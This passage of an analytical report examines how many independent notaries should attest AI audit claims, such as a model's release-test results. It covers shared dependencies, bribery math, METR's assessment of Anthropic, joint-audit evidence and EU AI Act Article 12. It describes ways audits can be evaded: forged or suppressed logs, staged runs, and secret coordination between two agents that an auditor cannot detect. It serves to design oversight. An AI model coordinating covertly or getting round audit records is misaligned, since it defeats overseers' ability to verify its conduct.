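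The team finds nothing for the other two fault types, which are an operator's later edits to the log and secret coordination between the two agents. This result follows from the team's assumption that an auditor can't detect either fault in a log that the operator can rewrite, so it doesn't depend on the two inputs. The assumption is reasonable for the edits.

The calculation covers faults that an auditor overlooks or doesn't report. It leaves out bribes and stolen keys, and it assumes that the attestation hardware and the outside witnesses are sound. It also leaves out false alarms, so it always makes more auditing look better than it would be in practice. The five-notary calculation, which includes a shared event, is more useful for bribery and theft.

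### How many notaries may share a dependency

The grades compare an auditor with the audited party. Five notaries that share nothing with the developer could each earn a high grade and still all use the same cloud company, so a regulator also has to compare the notaries with one another.

Suppose m of the n notaries share a dependency. By the counts given earlier, an attacker who takes it over can forge attestations alone when m is at least t, and an outage blocks every true statement when m is at least n − t + 1. Under 3-of-5, any two notaries can share a dependency without making either failure possible. Under 4-of-5, three can share one without making forgery possible, but an outage affecting two is enough to block every true statement.

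Spreading the notaries across cloud companies lowers the minimum chance of forgery, even if some notaries still share a company. Suppose three notaries on a 4-of-5 panel use the same cloud company, and an event there with a 1% chance corrupts all three. The forger still needs one of the other two. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, so there is a 9.75% chance that at least one is. The chance of forgery is then about 0.1%, compared with 1% when all five use the same company.

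### What notaries may share, and how to check

A regulator can ask about seven dependencies before it accepts a panel.

| Dependency | How it could fail for every notary at once | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | A developer threatens to cancel all five contracts | Contracts, payment records and declared conflicts of interest |
| Jurisdiction | One government orders all five to sign or stay silent | Where each notary and its parent company are registered, and where it keeps its key |
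| Cloud | An outage, or a stolen administrator account | Which company and account hosts each key and recorder, and whether the notary can work without it |
| Attestation hardware | Someone breaks one manufacturer's chips | The manufacturer and chip type in each hardware attestation |
| Software | A bug or a malicious update | Each notary's programs, their versions and who can update them |
| Data source | A false or incomplete feed | The route from M's answers to each signer, and each notary's raw log |
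| AI model | The same wrong answers pass every grader | The model and version each notary actually ran, and its results on errors the regulator has planted |

Some notaries will refuse to name their cloud company. Ghanem and Al-Bander don't count an auditor as independent if it doesn't disclose its components, and they cap its grade at 1. A regulator can similarly assume that all notaries that refuse share the same cloud company. The regulator also has to check what was running at the time of the test. The researchers cite a package of safety filters that loaded with most of its rules missing, even though its name and version hadn't changed.

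Five notaries that bill the same developer have the same reason to please it. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and pay the notaries itself. Developers could then no longer cancel the contracts, but the regulator would become the common payer, which may suit it better than it suits a customer or a court. Using notaries in different countries reduces the risk that one legal order reaches the whole panel, provided they aren't subsidiaries of the same parent company.

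Notaries that rely on the same software can fail together. In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although a transfer needed approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers altered what the signers saw when they approved the transaction. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators found the same malicious code on every machine used for signing, and that the machines had all loaded it from the cloud storage of one supplier, Safe. The investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself.

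A panel of notaries that all view R in the same program has the same weakness, because the program could display 200 passes while each notary signs the hash of a file that records 350. At least some of the notaries should compute the hash and read the file with a separately written program, on a machine that doesn't receive updates from the same supplier.

*Cloud and network.* The damage from a shared failure can depend on which notaries it takes offline, so counting how many use each product isn't enough. *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?* (2026) measured what happened in 2026 when a large group of computers running one program, Core Lightning, went offline together on a network that carries Bitcoin payments. The damage depended on whether the failure reached the network's hubs. One hub running different software mattered more to everyone else than the entire group did.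 A July attack on Tor, a system that hides where internet traffic comes from, reduced the payment network's reachability twice as much as the Core Lightning shutdown did.

In the release test, five notaries might use five different programs on five clouds while their recorders all send data through one switch in the developer's building. Unplugging that switch during the run would cut off all five notaries' data. A regulator can find a shared point of failure like this by asking each notary for the full route its data takes and looking for anything that appears in every route.

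*Attestation hardware.* Notaries may rely on trusted execution environments to show that their recording software is genuine. If someone breaks the manufacturer's root key, which vouches for every chip of that type, they can forge attestations that look real. Ghanem and Al-Bander list this attack as undetectable even at their highest evidence grade. The only protection is to limit how many notaries use the same manufacturer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the limit is two.

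A shared tool can cut off part of a record even if no one has altered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that hashes web pages and found 74 addresses where its instrument had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The hashes were correct but covered only the part of each file that the instrument had read. If five notaries opened a very long R through the same tool, all five would sign the same hash of the same incomplete file. The regulator can have each notary state the file's full length and whether its reading finished, and should make sure at least one notary reads R another way.

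*AI model.* Model names are a poor guide to shared errors, since models from different companies were nearly as alike as models from the same one. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A regulator could take 100 of M's wrong answers, mark them as correct and mix them into a practice file for the notaries to regrade. Suppose notaries A and B each miss 20 of the 100. If their errors were independent, they would miss about four of the same answers. If they miss 15 of the same answers, the formula above gives ρ = (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.69, and the two notaries count as about 1.2 reviewers.

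The regulator should give the same file to at least three notaries, because testing only two can't show whether some errors get past everyone. It also has to plant new errors in each practice file, or the notaries could tune their graders to catch the old ones.

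## Whether one notary is enough for high-stakes AI audit claims

The case for requiring more than one notary rests on four premises:

1. When a lot depends on a claim, somebody gains enough from a false attestation to make it worth corrupting or pressuring a single notary.
2. The relying party can't detect that notary's false signature, or its silence.
3. A second notary with separate observation makes the falsehood or the silence detectable.
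4. The second notary costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

If all four premises hold, a regulator deciding on M's release should require more than one signature. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the argument is much stronger for some claims than for others.

### Whether one notary is worth corrupting

In the KelpDAO case, attackers got a single verifier to approve a $292 million transfer, so the first premise is easy to accept where a signature releases money. A false test result releases no money immediately, and an evaluator that sells one puts all its future work at risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments. The paper proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, and some of its 48 authors work for organisations that carry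 out such assessments.

A notary that accepts a bribe damages its reputation only if it is caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a notary would lose $20 million of future business if caught and puts the chance of that at 10%. It would break even on a bribe of $2 million. A developer that gains $50 million from releasing model M early could easily pay that twice, so a second notary helps mainly because it may refuse the bribe and report it, not because it raises the total price. If each notary independently has a 30% chance of accepting, the developer succeeds 30% of the time with one notary and 9% of the time with two.

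According to Brundage and colleagues, developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may therefore soften a finding about the current one, even if nobody offers a bribe.

A developer may not need to corrupt or pressure anyone if it can hire a lenient notary. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make this kind of shopping harder, together with rules on money and conflicts of interest:

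- Payment must not depend on the audit's results. At the higher levels of assurance, it must come from somebody other than the audited company.
- An audit firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict where there are only a few companies to audit.
- Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold.
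- People who move between auditors and AI companies should go through a cooling-off period, and audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing.

They don't recommend a particular payer. Insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy are all candidates, but there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

These rules would make a single notary more trustworthy, and they are still needed when there are several. A developer that can choose its own notaries can choose three lenient ones, so the regulator still has to pick the panel.

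### What readers could check in METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment of Anthropic, which makes Claude, looks like a counterexample to the second premise, because a single outside evaluator contradicted the company's public account and told readers where evidence was missing.

The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

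In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's summary of the material it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys and about fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. An index of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analysing that index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

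In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. By METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97.

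KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

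Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

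One notary with deep access caught an understatement that no outside reader could have. That finding is fairly reliable because it comes from comparing two documents that still exist, and a regulator with the power to demand the private document could confirm it in an afternoon.

The twofold estimate is much harder to check. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR had misread that evidence, the public report might look the same. According to Infobae, METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. There is no sign that METR got it wrong, but the second premise is about whether readers could tell if it had.

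Readers could learn that evidence was missing only because METR's terms allowed it to say so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report (2026) that found the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is a decent record, but a regulator that relies on it depends on the companies continuing to let METR publish criticism.

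A second evaluator bound by the same redaction clause could have read the same material and made its own estimate, so that readers could compare the two estimates, though it couldn't have published the evidence either. METR has played a similar role. According to Brundage and colleagues, it once read the unredacted version of a safety document and so could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

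### Whether a second notary sees anything new

If two evaluators work from benchmark scores that the company collected, a false score will mislead both. The second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes or dishonesty, but not the company's. The third premise therefore depends on the evaluators making separate observations, which is hard to arrange when the audited party controls all the access.

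Brundage and colleagues deal with this by grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical engagement | Who audits | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | One organisation or a small team | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Accredited auditors under one lead | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
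| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, whom the company doesn't pay | Collusion among several parties, or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Several auditors become standard at AAL-3, the first level meant to catch most deliberate deception. AAL-3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Such an auditor helps the public only if it can publish its objection without the others' consent, as under the one-signature rule for dissents. Even then, Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 in very high-stakes situations.

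They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. So for now, even under this ambitious proposal, the public would usually have to rely on one lead auditor.

The release test is easier to observe than a whole company. Three notaries can each attach a recorder to the machine that runs M without needing access to the developer's internal messages or research plans. Notaries can therefore separately observe one event well before AAL-4 is feasible.

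Another objection is that each signer may work less carefully if others are signing too. Financial auditing has a long record of shared responsibility. French law requires listed companies to have two auditors, who work together and issue a joint opinion. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a paper by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

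The evidence that a second auditor improves audit quality is weak. Researchers often measure quality by abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that can't be explained by its cash flows or normal business. A large amount can be a sign of manipulation. Among Danish listed companies between 2002 and 2010, joint audits were associated with higher fees but no significant difference in abnormal accruals. IFAC calls the academic evidence overall inconclusive.

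*Joint Audits* (2018), which used French data, found that splitting the work more evenly between the two firms lowered quality and raised fees, compared with letting one firm do most of it. This supports the worry about shared responsibility, but the audited companies may differ in ways that affect the comparison. Richard, Francis and Vanstraelen (2009) found that French companies with less family control and more widely spread ownership were more likely to hire one of the four largest audit firms, and especially two of them.

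These results apply only partly to notaries. Joint auditors usually divide the accounts between them and review each other's work, so most items have one direct observer and one reviewer. If three notaries each record the whole run, every task has three direct observers. The French evidence counts against the cheaper plan, in which notary A records the first 200 tasks, notary B records the other 200, and both sign for all 400.

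The regulator should make each notary keep its own log and sign for that log alone. If notary B's log later turns out to be missing 50 answers, B can't say it thought A was watching. Danish law apparently had no specific rule on how two auditors should share the work, according to an academic account cited by H2A, the French audit regulator.

### The price of a second notary

Companies pay more for two auditors, though how much more is disputed. The CFO's *Joint audits*, an article by researchers, reports that French companies paid on average 34.9% more than British ones and 61.3% more than Italian ones, after controlling for differences between the companies and their audits. Without France's joint-audit rule, the researchers would have expected French fees to be similar to Italian ones and lower than British ones.

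The French audit regulator, then called H3C, disagrees. It describes the research on cost as inconclusive and says some of it suggests lower costs (H3C, 2022). Because H3C oversaw a joint-audit system, it had an interest in defending the joint-audit rule.

*Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting*, a study of 397 companies in France and Morocco from 2014 to 2023, finds that fees also differ significantly between types of auditor pair. Dropping the second auditor may not save much in the long run. Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, concluded that the fee discounts after Denmark's change didn't seem to reflect lasting efficiency gains, although the Danish market is small.

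Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AI audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. Suppose a full second audit costs another $1 million and the regulator requires both signatures. If each notary has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a false attestation falls from 5% to 0.25%. The second audit pays for itself if a false attestation would do more than about $21 million of harm ($1 million divided by 0.0475).

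The harm from a dangerous model could easily exceed that figure, but the harm from a customer-service chatbot probably wouldn't. The calculation also depends on the notaries failing independently. If they share so many suppliers that the second one lowers the risk by only one percentage point, the harm would have to exceed $100 million to justify adding it. So the fourth premise is true for some claims and false for others, and a regulator has to estimate the harm before deciding.

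Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, plus substantial time from two Anthropic researchers. The field has enough people to duplicate a few such assessments, but not all of them.

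Recording a run takes much less expertise than judging a company's risk. A notary needs competent security engineers to log M's inputs and outputs, hash the log and sign it, but it doesn't need anyone who can judge whether M is dangerous. An accounting firm, a university computing centre or the operator of a transparency log could do the recording, leaving the scarce evaluators free to interpret the results.

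Each extra party that holds confidential material can leak it. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. If each notary has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak among five notaries is about 9.6%.

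Notaries can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, using devices that the developer monitors, or keeping only hashes and encrypted logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, which already exist in company mergers, where a small team reads a rival's secrets in an isolated environment. But a notary that has to work on the developer's devices gives up some of its independence, and one that keeps only hashes can't regrade the answers later. Recorders are a reasonable compromise for the release test, since they don't need a copy of M's weights. A panel that reruns M does need a copy, and some developers will have good reasons to refuse to give a valuable model to five outside organisations.

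### One notary with legal liability and a public log

A regulator could keep a single notary, make it legally liable for false attestations, and require it to publish every attestation in a transparency log. This is cheaper than a panel. The log would expose later edits and most backdating, and with outside witnesses it would also expose split views. Liability would make the notary careful. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings by name.

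Liability has the same weakness as reputation, because somebody has to discover the falsehood before anyone can sue. The log records what the notary signed but contains nothing to compare it with. Liability also doesn't undo the harm. DigiNotar went bankrupt after its breach, and a bankrupt notary can't compensate everyone who relied on it. A notary deceived by a well-staged run may not be liable.

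The plan works well if the regulator also reruns a random sample of tests. If it reran one in five, the notary in the earlier example would face at least a 20% chance of being caught, and the break-even bribe would rise from $2 million to at least $4 million. Adding a $100 million fine would raise it to at least $24 million. Small notaries don't have $100 million, so the regulator would have to require insurance. For tests the regulator can rerun, this may be better value than a second notary.

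### Five arrangements for the release-test claim

The ratings in this table show how many notaries the developer has to corrupt. "None" means that the developer doesn't have to corrupt any, "weak" means one, "medium" means two and "strong" means three or more. In the second, fourth and fifth rows, each notary checks the hash of the weights on the machine and records the run itself. In the third row, all three notaries must sign, but each sees only the file the developer sends.

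| Arrangement | Forgery | Backdating | Equivocation | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer signs its own file | None | None | None | None |
| One notary records the run | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak: the notary can refuse to sign, or hide a run it saw |
| Three notaries cosign the developer's file | None | Strong | Strong | Weak: any one can block the file, and none sees an extra run |
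| 2-of-3, with separate observation | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium: two can block, and hiding a run that all saw takes three |
| 3-of-5, with separate observation | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong: three are needed to block, and five to hide a run that all saw |

A single notary that watched the run protects better against forgery than three notaries that cosign the same file. A regulator that counts signatures would wrongly rate the three cosigners higher. A log with outside witnesses would establish the date and content of R at a lower cost than the cosigners.

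Requiring signatures from two of three notaries, or three of five, gives weak protection against equivocation, in which conflicting versions of a claim are each attested. Two groups large enough to attest a claim may have only one notary in common, so a single dishonest notary can sign both versions while each honest notary sees only one. A log checked by independent witnesses would reduce the risk, as would requiring four signatures from the panel of five.

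The suppression ratings cover only runs that the notaries could see. None of the five arrangements detects a run on a second cluster that the notaries do not cover. The ratings also assume that no single attack could reach several notaries through a shared dependency.

For a release where a false pass could do serious harm, a sensible minimum is to require attestation from two of three notaries, with separate observation and a witnessed log. This tolerates one corrupt notary, and the release isn't delayed if one notary goes offline the week before.

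### Claims that one notary can settle

One notary is enough when someone else can later check its statement against independent evidence. Only some parts of the release-test claim can be checked this way, so a regulator can treat the parts separately.

One notary is enough to establish that the file R existed before release if it immediately puts the file's hash in a public log. The log's timestamp and witnesses then support the notary's date, so a second notary would add little.

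One notary is also enough for the score if the regulator can get the weights and rerun M. If it can't get them, or the test is too expensive to repeat, the regulator needs at least two notaries that watched the run.

A rerun can't establish when the original run took place or under what conditions. If the decision depends on these facts, one notary isn't enough, because nobody can check them afterward.

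One notary can refute a developer's claim that file R holds every result by producing a genuine record of a run missing from the file. Even five notaries can't establish the claim from the developer's files, because those files can't show whether any results were left out.

The same approach works for other audit claims. An agent's bank transfer leaves a record at the bank. If the bank is independent of the agent's operator, that record can serve as a second observation, and one additional notary may be enough. If an agent gives an instruction to a machine and nobody else logs it, a single dishonest witness could invent or hide the event, so a high-stakes decision needs two witnesses. A claim that a large training run used only approved data is close to the worst case, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the run and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

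Some claims are judgements about things a recorder can't observe, such as whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. Two honest evaluators with the same access could reach different numbers, and the public would learn something from the size of the disagreement.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which companies that sell tamper-evident records often cite, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use, but Article 12 doesn't require a notary.

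The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. Other articles of the Act require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

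Article 12 has no provisions on hashes, signatures, outside clocks, transparency logs or a second signer. A company can write and store the logs itself, which puts them in the first row of the table. A company that wants its logs to convince a sceptical court could have a notary sign the hash of the latest entry every day. This would cost very little, but it would protect only the entries the company had logged.

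The release test mostly falls outside the article. A general-purpose model such as M isn't a high-risk system on its own, although it can become part of one. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU's voluntary Code of Practice spells out. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified assessors. They also report that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed as of January 2026.

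The Act, as passed in 2024, applied Article 12 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to it.
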